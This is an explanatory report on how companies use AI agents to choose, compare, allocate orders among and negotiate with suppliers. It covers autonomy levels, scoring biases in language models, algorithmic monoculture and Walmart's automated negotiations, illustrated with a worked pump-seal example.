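# AI decisions about suppliers: what firms automate and where they keep human approval

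## How companies choose suppliers and where AI enters

Procurement is how a company obtains goods and services from other firms, from identifying a need to making the last payment. Spending on suppliers typically takes up more than half of a company's budget, so small price differences and late or faulty deliveries matter. Sourcing is the part of procurement that involves finding, comparing and choosing suppliers. Companies have long used software to keep purchasing records and send orders. They now also use AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that can take actions, such as sending a request or placing an order, as well as give advice. Most companies still want a person to approve the decision to take on or drop a supplier.

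In an invented example, a pump maker buys 100,000 seals a year from Supplier A at $4.00 each, and 98% arrive on time. Supplier B, which the pump maker has never used, quotes $3.60 and delivers 90% on time. Switching would cut the yearly bill from $400,000 to $360,000, but late seals would rise from 2,000 to 10,000 a year. The $40,000 saving does not account for these delays, the cost of testing Supplier B's seals, or the cost of any that fail inside a customer's pump.

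### From need to payment

A purchase begins with a specification, which states what the goods must do. For a pump seal, it covers the dimensions, the material, the liquid and temperature the seal must withstand, and the tolerances the pump maker will accept. Buyers often write these requests loosely, and catalogues often omit the property that matters. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a buyer who needs a replacement pump for a corrosive liquid and finds a catalogue entry with the right category and flow rate but no details of the seal. Alibaba trained a language model to help turn such requests into hard requirements, preferences and open questions. In the design it proposes for the next stage, software compares each hard requirement with the product record and marks it satisfied, violated or unknown. A missing or outdated certificate counts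 as unknown, and a product with any unknown is ineligible until someone supplies the evidence.

Alibaba tested only the part of the chain that handles requests. When converting requests into structured form, its model exactly matched the reference answer about three percentage points more often than a comparison model without the extra industrial training. In a live trial, the number of satisfied inquiries rose by 8.3%. Neither figure measures how often the goods turned out to be suitable.

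Once a company has a specification, it searches for firms that could meet it. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) simulated a large company with 200 specialist agents. One agent looks for suppliers by combining the company's own spending data with outside market information, and another guides new suppliers through registration. The three researchers work at the business-software firm SAP, so their list of agents gives a fair idea of what SAP regards as plausible, but it is a research list and the agents may not exist as products.

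The next step is qualification, in which a supplier must pass tests, audits and paperwork checks before the company may use its goods. In practice, these checks are spread over several stages. CIPS's *Procurement and Supply Cycle*, a thirteen-stage scheme from a professional body for buyers, puts a first screening of finances and capabilities before the formal invitation to bid, and credit checks, supplier visits, technical audits and product samples after the bids arrive. AI can collect and read the certificates, flag those that have expired, and summarise audit reports. But somebody still has to visit the factory and run Supplier B's seal on a test bench for the required hours.

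The company then sends out a request for quotations, which states the quantity, specification and delivery terms and asks for a price. Drafting this request is a routine task for a language model, and several agents on the SAP list do it or manage the exchange of documents that follows. The offers must then be compared, even though their layouts, units and conditions differ. AI can extract the figures and put them side by side, such as a price of $3.60 against $4.00 and on-time delivery of 90% against 98%. It can also rank the offers, but the ranking depends on how much punctual delivery is worth, which someone has to decide.

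Companies may then negotiate price, payment terms, delivery or warranty. Some software only advises the human negotiator, while other software negotiates directly with the supplier. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers. These contracts are part of Walmart's tail spend, the many small purchases that buyers rarely have time to negotiate, so the agents mostly do work that nobody was doing before.

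The award is the decision to give a contract or order to a particular supplier. AI can do all the preparation for this decision and write the award letter afterwards. The purchase order then commits the company to a quantity and a date. *Flowr* (2026) describes a system for supermarket chains in which an ordering agent weighs delivery times, minimum quantities, past prices and current stock. The agent chooses between suppliers and drafts the order for a person to approve.

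When the seals arrive, the warehouse counts and inspects them, and the accounts department compares the invoice with the order and the record of receipt before it pays. Much of this work is matching documents, which suits software well. The SAP list includes agents that read invoices, trace missing receipts, propose ways to settle disputes and look for patterns of fraud across many suppliers. Matching documents cannot reveal that a seal is slightly too thin unless somebody has measured it and entered the result.

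As a contract nears its end, the company reviews the supplier's record and renews the contract, renegotiates it or lets it expire. AI can track whether the supplier is meeting its obligations and warn of a renewal date months ahead, so the company has time to look for alternatives.

Early AI tools were concentrated in the first steps of this sequence. OECD's *AI in public procurement* cites a 2023 study of the AI functions offered by public purchasing platforms: 54% served planning and other work before a tender, 31% the tender itself, and only 4% the supply phase, when goods are ordered and delivered. Another 11% covered the whole cycle. These figures describe government buyers and predate most AI agents. *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (Zhang, May 2026) describes systems that trigger restocking orders, choose suppliers within preset parameters and, in some cases, authorise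 payment.

### Reorder, award and supplier switch

"Letting AI buy" can mean three different decisions. A reorder is a repeat purchase from an approved supplier on terms already agreed. The pump maker reorders when it calls for another batch of Supplier A's seals, deciding only the quantity and the date. An award is the choice of which supplier gets the business. A supplier switch moves all or part of a purchase from the current supplier to another.

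Awards and switches can overlap. When the pump maker invites bids, it makes an award whichever supplier wins, but it switches only if Supplier B replaces Supplier A. Reorders can overlap with switches too, when a company has two approved suppliers for one part and lets software divide each order between them. *Generalizable simulation framework for the request-to-order process* (2025), a study of purchasing for ships, treats choosing suppliers and allocating orders among them as linked but distinct problems, the first often strategic and the second closer to daily operations. Yet a change in allocation can move most of the volume from one supplier to the other without anyone having decided to switch.

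Zhang gives a hypothetical example of how this could go wrong. A manufacturer buys electronic components under a long-term agreement. When a disruption cuts the supply, its purchasing platform shifts volume to a second supplier, as its settings allow. The parts arrive on time, but the second supplier has different warranty terms and dispute procedures, and defects rise some weeks later. The purchasing team then has to work out whether anyone had authorised the substitution and whether the rules had ever required an equivalent warranty. A platform built for routine orders could plausibly cause this problem.

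A mistaken reorder usually costs little to fix. The pump maker ends up with too many good seals and orders fewer next time. A mistaken contract award can be expensive because it ties the pump maker to a price or volume for the length of the contract, though the contract at least sets the terms of exit. A supplier switch is the hardest of these decisions to undo. Supplier B's seals go into pumps that are sold to customers, and a weakness in the material may show only after months of use. The pump maker can quickly cancel its next order from Supplier B, but that doesn't fix the seals already in service. Meanwhile, Supplier A may have sold its capacity to another customer, or may take the business back only at a higher price.

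In the 1960s, researchers studying industrial buying made a similar distinction between the straight rebuy, the modified rebuy and the new task. Research from the 1970s found that straight rebuys took from one week to seven months, while modified rebuys and new tasks could take from seven months to five years. Software has since shortened the paperwork, but it has had less effect on the time it takes to establish that a seal is reliable.

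### The software involved

Fixed rules are the oldest kind of purchasing software. A typical rule orders a set quantity when stock falls below a set level, or blocks an invoice that exceeds the order by more than a set percentage. Rules are well suited to enforcing limits because anyone can read them and predict their results, but they handle situations their writers did not foresee poorly. *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (2026) compares delivery dates from a rule-based system, which uses transit tables and cutoff times, with those from trained models. The rule-based dates missed most of the late deliveries, and the trained models identified a substantially larger share. These were deliveries to customers rather than from suppliers, so the result applies to purchasing only by analogy.

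Optimisation models search for the best plan under stated conditions. Suppose the pump maker wants the lowest bill for 100,000 seals but requires at least 96% to arrive on time. If it buys *b* seals from Supplier B, the bill is $400,000 − $0.40*b*, and 98,000 − 0.08*b* seals arrive on time. To keep that number at 96,000 or more, *b* can be at most 25,000, which saves $10,000 compared with buying everything from Supplier A. Without that condition, the cheapest plan is to buy everything from Supplier B, which saves $40,000. The calculation is correct in both cases, but people choose whether to require 96%. Researchers have long tried to bring such choices into the calculation. *Ex Ante Estimation of Payable Relief and Compensation Timing for Supplier Selection* (2026) describes how Ghodsypour and O'Brien combined a method for turning judgments about suppliers into weights with a linear programme,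 a standard optimisation technique, that calculates how much to order from each.

Trained predictors estimate something unknown, such as a delivery date or the chance of a defect, from patterns in past records. The model in *Process-Aware Procurement Lead Time Prediction for Shipyard Delay Mitigation* (2026) forecasts how long a shipyard will wait for prefabricated pipe sections. It learns from a log of every activity in the purchasing process and the features of each pipe section, and it outperformed the comparison methods at predicting production time, finishing time and total purchasing time. Such a forecast gives planners time to react but does not choose a supplier. It also requires past deliveries to learn from, and the pump maker has years of them from Supplier A but none from Supplier B.

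Unlike all of these systems, an AI agent can read an email, a data sheet or a contract, decide on a next step, call another program and write to a supplier. It may well use an optimisation model for calculations and a predictive model for delivery dates, all within fixed rules. This flexibility makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict than a rule's. Agents can also have difficulty finding the right tool. In the SAP simulation, both designs that Dhanyamraju and colleagues tested did well when they had fewer than ten specialist agents to choose from but scored lower with 200, especially on simple tasks. The researchers suspect that a large pool contains too many similar agents.

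### How much the AI may do alone

After choosing its software, a company has to decide how much to let it do on its own. Scales for this long predate AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Three levels are enough for purchasing.

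At the lowest degree of automation, the AI only recommends. It may compare offers and fill in the order form, but nothing takes effect without human sign-off, meaning approval by a named person. In *Flowr*, the ordering agent passes its draft to a second agent for transmission and shows it to a person for approval at the same time. That person can stop the order only if the second agent waits for their decision.

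At the middle degree, the AI acts within limits. It completes ordinary purchases alone and refers the rest to a person before buying. The limits work best as guardrails, which are fixed restrictions, such as a spending cap, that other software enforces outside the model. Zhang recommends that companies encode spending limits, approved supplier lists, substitution rules and the triggers for calling in a person before any automatic order goes out. Amazon's agents for buying business software follow this principle. The customer sets a budget, permitted categories and rules that send certain purchases to a person, according to UA.News' *Amazon launches AI agents for business software procurement*. A company could instead tell the agent to ask whenever a decision is important, but Feng and colleagues note that the agent must first recognise that the decision is important.

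At the highest degree of autonomy, the AI acts and people check afterwards by reading logs, sampling orders or investigating complaints. The human observer described by Feng and colleagues can only watch and press an emergency stop, but a purchasing department can normally also cancel an order that hasn't shipped or send goods back. This approach therefore works fairly well for reorders. After a supplier switch, however, the pumps may have left the factory before anyone checks the decision.

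Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision and isn't determined by its capability, so a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action while a less capable one runs alone on a narrow task. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority, the set of decisions a system may make, from autonomy, how independently it makes them in practice. The paper proposes measuring autonomy task by task, from records of when the agent received a job, asked for advice or approval, or shared the work. In its simulation of a supply chain, more autonomy was only weakly linked to cost, and it helped firms far from the final customer but harmed those close to it.

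Only 18% of the procurement organisations in a Gartner survey had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve, according to MHL News' *AI Not Reducing Purchasing Cost for Supply Chain*. Companies that write anything down tend to write down an agent's authority, but its autonomy in practice can differ. The pump maker might authorise an agent to reorder seals from Supplier A and find that it asks a buyer about every batch, which saves no time. Or it might allow the agent only to recommend suppliers, but employ a buyer who approves each recommendation without reading it. The agent then effectively decides whether to switch to Supplier B, although it has no authority to do so.

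## How software compares suppliers and recommends one

A company can rank competing offers with a weighted score. The buyer picks the criteria and gives each one a weight, so that the weights sum to 1. The buyer then converts each supplier's result on each criterion into a score between 0 and 1, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. The supplier with the highest total wins. Buyers did this in spreadsheets long before AI, and some AI agents now do the same.

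### Weighted scoring

If the pump maker cares only about price and punctuality, the formula is:

score = *w* × (lowest price ÷ price) + (1 − *w*) × on-time share

Here *w* is the weight on price. Supplier A gets 3.60 ÷ 4.00 = 0.90 for price and 0.98 for punctuality, while Supplier B gets 1.00 and 0.90. With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), Supplier B wins by 0.95 to 0.94. With *w* = 0.4, Supplier A wins by 0.948 to 0.940. The scores are equal when 0.98 − 0.08*w* = 0.90 + 0.10*w*, which gives *w* = 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. The seals are the same whichever weight is used, so the person who sets the weight chooses the supplier, perhaps without realising it, since few people could explain why price deserves 50% and not 40%.

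The conversion into points matters just as much and usually gets less attention. Suppose the software scores lateness by dividing the lowest late share by each supplier's late share. Supplier A, with 2% of seals late, gets 1.00, and Supplier B, with 10% late, gets 0.20. At equal weights Supplier A wins by 0.95 to 0.60, and the recommendation switches to Supplier B only when *w* rises above about 0.89. Both methods use the same delivery records and neither contains a mistake, but the gap between the suppliers is small when the software compares on-time shares (98% and 90%) and large when it compares late shares (2% and 10%).

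The question is often easier to ask in dollars. Switching saves $40,000 a year and adds 8,000 late seals, so the pump maker saves $5 for each extra late seal. If a late seal costs more than that in idle workers and rush freight, switching loses money. A production manager can probably estimate this cost, but would struggle to estimate *w*.

In *Flowr*, the supermarket ordering system, the written instructions to the language model give delivery reliability a weight of 40%, price 35% and lead time, the wait between order and delivery, 25%. The instructions do not explain how to turn prices and days into points, so the model has to work that out itself and might not do it the same way every time. Under the same instructions, an item goes to a manager if confidence in the demand forecast is below 0.70, if no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80, or if demand is more than 40% above its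 four-week average.

One sample order included a switch of rice supplier. The usual supplier charged $6.40 a bag but had a reliability score of 0.71, below the 0.75 threshold that requires the agent to look for an alternative. The agent chose another supplier at $7.10 a bag, noted the 10.9% price increase and marked the line for review. The order total already included the more expensive rice, so a manager who approved the draft unchanged would also have approved the switch. The line showed the price increase but not the new supplier's reliability score, which was the reason for paying more.

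Supply chain managers rated the draft orders 4.7 out of 5 for correctness, completeness and usability. The agent produced in one run what had taken staff several hours per planning cycle. The rating does not measure whether the orders reduced empty shelves or waste.

### Dividing an order between suppliers

A company can use a weighted score to choose one supplier, or it can split its purchases. When the pump maker required 96% of its seals to arrive on time, the cheapest plan was to buy 25,000 from Supplier B, which saved $10,000. That calculation left out the cost of having a second supplier. Someone has to audit the supplier, inspect its deliveries and manage the account, however little the company buys.

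Order-allocation models include this cost. For each supplier *i*, let *x*ᵢ be the quantity bought, *p*ᵢ the price, *C*ᵢ the supplier's capacity and *F*ᵢ the fixed yearly cost of using it. Let *y*ᵢ equal 1 if the company uses the supplier and 0 if it does not. The software then looks for the quantities that minimise the sum of *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *F*ᵢ*y*ᵢ over all suppliers, subject to these conditions:

- The quantities *x*ᵢ add up to the company's demand.
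- Each *x*ᵢ is at most *C*ᵢ*y*ᵢ, so no supplier exceeds its capacity and an unused supplier gets nothing.
- If the company wants a backup, the *y*ᵢ add up to at least 2, and each supplier in use gets at least a minimum quantity.

Without the minimum quantity, the software could satisfy the two-supplier rule by marking a second supplier as used and ordering nothing from it.

Suppose each supplier costs the pump maker $5,000 a year to manage, either could make all 100,000 seals, and the minimum quantity is 20,000. Without the two-supplier rule, the cheapest plan buys every seal from Supplier B for $365,000. With the rule, the pump maker buys 80,000 seals from Supplier B and 20,000 from Supplier A for a total of $378,000. The rule adds $13,000 a year, $8,000 because Supplier A's seals are more expensive and $5,000 to manage Supplier A. The $5,000 management cost also halves the $10,000 saving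 from the plan that kept 96% of seals on time.

The $13,000 buys the pump maker protection against a fire, bankruptcy or export ban that stops Supplier B's deliveries. Supplier A would still be making approved seals and might be able to make more, whereas a company with one supplier would have to start qualifying another. If the chance of such a stoppage is 5% a year, the rule pays for itself when the backup would prevent losses of more than $260,000 (13,000 ÷ 0.05). A person has to make this comparison because the model does not include it.

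The rule also counts suppliers without checking whether they are independent, so it helps little if both buy their rubber from the same plant. It reduces the number of late seals only modestly, from 10,000 a year with Supplier B alone to 8,400.

*Real-time large-scale supplier order assignments across two-tiers of a supply chain* (2022) applied a larger model of this kind to a manufacturing company and its suppliers. Orders cost least when the model bought from one supplier, and they cost more the more evenly it had to divide them between two. This is partly mathematical, because adding a requirement can only rule out plans and so can never make the cheapest plan cheaper. A company that judges its software only by purchase cost will therefore always see a backup supplier as an unnecessary expense.

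### What language models add

Besides extracting figures from quotes, a language model can let a buyer query an optimisation model without programming. Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions*, describe a process in which the language model receives the buyer's question with examples of earlier questions and the code that answered them. It then writes a small change to the existing optimisation model, such as one extra condition. The optimisation software solves the changed model, and the language model explains the difference in plain language. The company uses the new plan only for comparison, and its data can stay on its own systems.

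The pump maker's buyer might ask what it would cost to keep at least half the business with Supplier A. The language model adds the condition that Supplier A must supply at least 50,000 seals, and the optimisation software returns a plan that costs $390,000, which is $12,000 more than the two-supplier plan. Because the optimisation software does the arithmetic, a mistake is most likely when the language model translates the question. If the model accidentally applied the condition to Supplier B, which already supplies 80,000 seals, the software would report no extra cost, and a busy buyer could easily believe it.

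Microsoft uses this method in the supply chain for its cloud data centres. Its optimisation software chooses which hardware supplier will fill each request for servers, when the servers will arrive and where in the data centre they will go. Planners who wanted to know why a decision was made used to ask the engineers, which could take days. They can now ask the system what it would cost to install some servers a week earlier or close a warehouse for a week. Simchi-Levi and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, report that the system used GPT-4, answered with about 90% accuracy and saved planners an estimated 23% of the time they spent investigating such decisions. A related tool that explains monthly changes in demand for servers cut that job from about a week to minutes.

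GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer translation errors, but better models may not solve the problem of vague questions. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of a planner who asks whether the company can use a factory "better", which could mean at lower cost or with higher output. Similarly, a buyer who asks which seal supplier is better leaves the language model to set the weight of price against punctuality. The researchers also warn that there were not yet good tools for checking an optimisation model that a language model writes from scratch. If a condition is missing, the software gives no error message and finds the best plan as if that condition did not exist.

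Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that an unnamed carmaker used a language model to read thousands of its supplier contracts. The model found clauses that promised a lower price once orders passed a certain volume. The purchasing department had usually not claimed these reductions because the contracts were so complex, and claiming them saved the company millions of dollars. This is a short account of a success and doesn't give error rates or the cost of checking, but the finding was easy to verify by looking up the clauses.

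An overlooked discount clause can also change a comparison. If Supplier A's contract grants 5% off for orders above 80,000 seals a year, its real price is $3.80. Using that price raises its score at equal weights from 0.94 to 0.964, which puts it ahead of Supplier B without any change in the weights.

### Missing data and missing costs

Supplier B's on-time share of 90% is less certain than Supplier A's 98% because the pump maker has no past orders with Supplier B and must get the figure from Supplier B itself or from other customers. If the figure is based on 50 deliveries, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 79% and 96%. With all criteria weighted equally, Supplier B loses its lead if the true share is below 88%. Old figures are also unreliable, because a supplier that was punctual two years ago may since have lost staff or taken on too many customers, and a yearly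 average will take months to show the change.

When a figure is missing, a language model may guess based on reputation. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested this with 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured some websites and avoided others. The researchers then compared pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer. When a model picked only one of the two, it typically picked the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site. With the sites reversed, the figure was 2%.

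Hiding the websites' names or supplying the missing information weakened the preference. A well-known seal maker could plausibly benefit in the same way when its data sheet leaves out a test result, although this finding concerns websites rather than manufacturers. Alibaba's proposed rule would prevent this kind of guess by making a product with a missing certificate ineligible until someone supplies it. Buyers can also remove supplier names before the comparison, although the names sometimes carry useful information.

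Some costs never appear in the data because the purchasing system has no field for them. It records the price of a seal, but it may not record the hours an engineer spends testing a new one, or that Supplier A sends someone to the factory on a Saturday when a pump leaks. Both the scoring formula and the allocation model treat an unrecorded cost as zero. This favours the new supplier, because the system includes its price but leaves out most of the costs of switching. A person who knows about such a cost can add it to the model as a one-off charge, but the software cannot prompt anyone to do so if the cost is not recorded anywhere.

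### The order and wording of the options

A recommendation should not depend on which quote comes first in the list. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) used a mock online shop to test whether a product's position affects which one AI models buy. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, taken from real Amazon listings in categories such as staplers and washing machines. For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomly changing position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges such as "Sponsored". They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy one product. The random changes allowed the researchers to separate the effect of position from that of product quality.

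All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 picked 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was picked about five times as often in the middle of the top row. The researchers also calculated that a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could, without losing sales, roughly double its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and raise it by about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

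In a separate test, the products were identical except that one was cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time when the price difference was small, and some older models did much worse. Larger discounts, such as the 10% that Supplier B offers, reduced the errors considerably.

Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the bias. It also persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data, which is closer to what a purchasing system would send. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom. A company could therefore get a different recommendation from the same quotes because the AI provider had changed the model.

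The shopping instructions in this experiment asked only for something good for a typical person. A buyer who supplies a specification and weights leaves less room for position to affect the choice. The effect of position also varies between models. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, and most were much more likely to choose a product with higher ratings. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, responded so strongly to the order of the options that better ratings could not offset it.

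In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much being listed first is worth as a share of a product's price. They showed models two closely matched products and raised the price of one until the models chose it only half the time. GPT-4o picked the first option in 56% of trials, and in about 65% when little else separated the two. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for price-sensitive models, but 14% for GPT-4o mini. Supplier A's seals cost 11% more than Supplier B's. If the two suppliers were otherwise equal, listing Supplier A first would probably not change the price-sensitive models' answer, but it could change GPT-4o mini's.

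Wording had an effect too. Buecheler and colleagues tested twelve truthful versions of one product description. The price premium GPT-4o accepted ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%, depending on the version. Suppliers can exploit this deliberately, but a supplier can also gain an advantage by accident if its quote is better written.

Most of the models in these price tests are old. In 2026 Wadi and Ma ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with data on human shoppers. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort, a cheaper setting in which they work through a problem less. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most of its models and more in its human participants. The order of the quotes is therefore probably a modest problem for a strong model with clear instructions,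 but a larger one for a cheap model choosing between similar offers. The preference for certain websites may be more persistent. Song and colleagues found it in recent models such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and within the Qwen and Llama families it was stronger in the newer models.

A company can avoid much of this by giving the language model less to decide. The model extracts prices and delivery records from the quotes, and ordinary code calculates the score, so the order of the quotes doesn't affect it. Where the comparison needs judgement, the company can run it several times with the quotes shuffled. The pump maker's two offers, at 0.95 and 0.94, are close enough that the answer might well change between runs, in which case the buyer would have little reason to rely on the recommendation.

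### Whether buyers will crowd onto the same suppliers

If many companies use the same few models to compare suppliers, they may all choose the same ones. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain kind. Most orders could then go to a few suppliers, which might run out of capacity or raise their prices, while other suppliers never get the orders they need to build a record. If one of the favoured suppliers fails, many buyers will run short at once.

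The argument depends on models having similar preferences, and the evidence on this is mixed. Of the 12 websites that Song and colleagues examined most closely, only two were favoured by some models and avoided by others. But in the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Allouah and colleagues did find some stapler brands that never sold.

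*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a market in which 50 AI agents, each acting for a company with goods to ship, chose among 20 trucking firms every day for 30 days. Each agent saw the firms' prices, customer ratings and sizes, and ranked its top three. Firms had limited capacity and raised their prices when they turned work away. On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 agents ranked the same firm first. The most common first choice was the same for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

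The market then corrected some of this. Within days, full trucks forced shipments onto other firms, and rising prices led agents to choose cheap newcomers. One newcomer had a true reliability of 0.90 but a displayed rating of 0.25, based on four early reviews. Its rating rose to 0.84 by the end of the month, after it had carried 81 loads. The three most popular firms' share of first choices fell from 79% on the first day to about 42%, compared with 18% for random choice. With this correction, the average price shippers paid rose by about 80%.

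Showing how much capacity each firm had left that day cut concentration by about a third and doubled the shippers' net benefit. Mixing models from the three companies had no clear effect. Fixing the order of the list had no clear effect either, which suggests that position mattered little once prices and ratings differed. Ezaki and colleagues also replaced the language models with a fixed scoring formula that used the same weights for every shipper. When all 20 firms were on the list, only 23% of loads got a truck, against roughly 90% with the language models. Crowding can therefore happen without a language model, and a popular spreadsheet template with standard weights could cause it if enough buyers used it on the same data.

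The agents in this simulation shared one set of instructions and differed only in their stated priorities, so the researchers regard the first-day result as an upper bound. Real companies have their own contracts, delivery records and lists of approved suppliers. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture more generally in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They consider decisions such as hiring and lending, and conclude that several common objections fail and the rest are not decisive. Their argument applies only partly to purchasing, because a lender can approve any number of good applicants, whereas a seal factory can make only a limited number of seals.

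No study of a real supply chain appears to have shown AI buyers concentrating their orders on the same suppliers. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which tests whether language models make the same choices in coordination games, cites field evidence of this, but from cryptocurrency markets. If it happens in purchasing, it will probably appear first in freight and catalogue goods, where a buyer can change suppliers within a day. Makers of pump seals have more protection because every new customer must test their product before buying.

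## What automated negotiation with suppliers has achieved

Negotiation can improve a supplier's quote, which the methods for comparing suppliers take as given. In 2019, Walmart licensed software to negotiate with suppliers, so several years of company results are available. Researchers have since tested how well language models bargain without supervision.

### How an automated negotiation runs

People do much of the work before the software sends its first message. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) describes a pilot in which Walmart's buyers chose the suppliers and wrote the negotiation scenarios, with help from the departments whose budgets paid for the goods. Lawyers checked the script and the contract it would produce. For each term, the software needs a target, a limit it may not cross and a list of things it can offer in return. Pactum, which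 supplies Walmart's software, says on its product page *Capture savings* that customers can set different limits by region, category or business unit.

Suppose the pump maker pays Supplier A $4.00 a seal, 30 days after the invoice, and wants better terms. The buyer sets a target of $3.90 and a limit of $4.00. In return, the software may offer payment after 10 days. It may also offer 60 days' notice of cancellation, since the pump maker can currently cancel the contract without notice.

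The software writes to a salesperson at Supplier A and proposes $3.90 with the other terms unchanged. The salesperson answers with $3.97. The software can do better than splitting the difference by finding a term that matters more to the supplier than to the pump maker, such as faster payment. If the pump maker borrows at 6% a year, paying 20 days sooner costs it about 1.3 cents a seal. The software can therefore offer faster payment in exchange for a price of $3.92, which leaves the pump maker 6.7 cents a seal better off than under the present contract.

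If the salesperson accepts, the software fills in the agreed contract. If Supplier A asks for something outside the limits, such as a price that rises with the cost of rubber, the software passes the case to a buyer. The European firm Duvo.ai answers suppliers' price proposals on behalf of retailers, and its software alerts the retailer when a supplier gets angry or rejects too many offers, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026).

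The software in Walmart's pilot followed structured scripts. Suppliers could make counter-offers and take their time, but some complained that they couldn't go back to an earlier step. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* presents this rigidity as an advantage, because the outcomes are deterministic and don't surprise the buyer. Language models are less predictable, so good results from scripted software don't show that language models would do as well.

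### Why tail spend came first

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. According to Harvard Business Review, hiring more buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than it brought in. The sums involved are small. Genuine Cable Group, an American company with 1,200 employees, buys only $10,000 of goods a year from some suppliers. Saving 1.5% on such a contract would bring in $150, which would hardly pay for a day of a buyer's time.

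With software, each additional negotiation costs very little once someone has written the scenario. Walmart's chatbot can run 2,000 negotiations at once. Genuine Cable Group took on little financial risk because its software provider agreed to take its fee out of the savings.

Mistakes in tail spend also do limited damage. Walmart began with things it uses itself, such as shopping carts and fleet services, and left out the products it sells. It invited only suppliers it had already approved, so it didn't have to qualify new ones. The chatbot worked on improving existing contracts and played no part in switching suppliers. The pump maker could use similar software for gloves and pallets with little risk, and for seals too, as long as the software only renegotiated with Supplier A.

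Firms started with tail spend, where they may not have negotiated at all before. If so, any improvement in terms is a gain from automation, but it doesn't show whether the software bargains better than a person would.

### What companies report

The main published results use different comparisons.

| Company and scope | Result | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart Canada, pilot in 2021 with 89 suppliers | 64% agreed, 1.5% saved, 11 days on average | Existing terms, which people had rarely negotiated | Harvard Business Review |
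| Walmart after extension to the United States, Chile and South Africa | 68% agreed, 3% saved | Existing terms | Harvard Business Review |
| Walmart's chatbot in later use, including mid-sized suppliers | 7% to 10% saved | Probably existing terms | MIT Sloan Management Review |
| Walmart International, all automated negotiation, over $7 billion of spending | 5% or more gained | Negotiation by people | MIT Sloan Management Review |
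| Maersk, all automated negotiation, $1 billion of spending a year | 7% to 8% saved | Negotiation by people | MIT Sloan Management Review |

Walmart invited about 100 suppliers to the pilot, and 89 took part. The 64% that reached a deal is a share of those 89, or about 57 suppliers. Walmart had expected the pilot to pay for itself if 20% agreed. It looked for cases with accurate data and a clear opportunity to improve the payment terms, and its buyers nominated suppliers that would welcome a chance to negotiate, so the suppliers were not a random sample. Michael DeWitt, one of the article's four authors, ran the project at Walmart.

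Even the basic figures differ between accounts. Harvard Business Review reports that Walmart extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. Pactum's *Campaigns Agents*, another of the vendor's product pages, claims an average extension of 35 days, with 72% of suppliers agreeing. If Walmart previously paid after 10 days, the first figure means 25 extra days and the second means 35. Pactum may be describing a later and larger programme, but the repeated 35 suggests that somebody misread the original result. The 3% saving also appears to come from the vendor, since Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes it to Pactum.

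The rise in savings from 1.5% to as much as 10% doesn't necessarily mean the software got better at bargaining. After the pilot, Walmart rewrote the scripts, but it also added countries, larger suppliers and new categories such as transport. Some of these probably had more room for savings than the shopping carts in the Canadian pilot.

The results for Maersk and Walmart International compare automation with human negotiators, but they include e-auctions, in which suppliers watch their rank on a screen and bid against one another. E-auctions are much older than AI agents. Maersk was already pushing its buyers to use them in 2009 and had held more than 10,000 by June 2023. In 2022, Walmart used e-auctions for 65% of its indirect spending, meaning goods and services it doesn't resell. An e-auction can bring 150 suppliers into several rounds of bidding in about two hours, and the extra competition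 could explain most of the savings. Buyers at both companies could also opt out when an auction didn't suit a purchase, which would make the automated cases look better than the rest.

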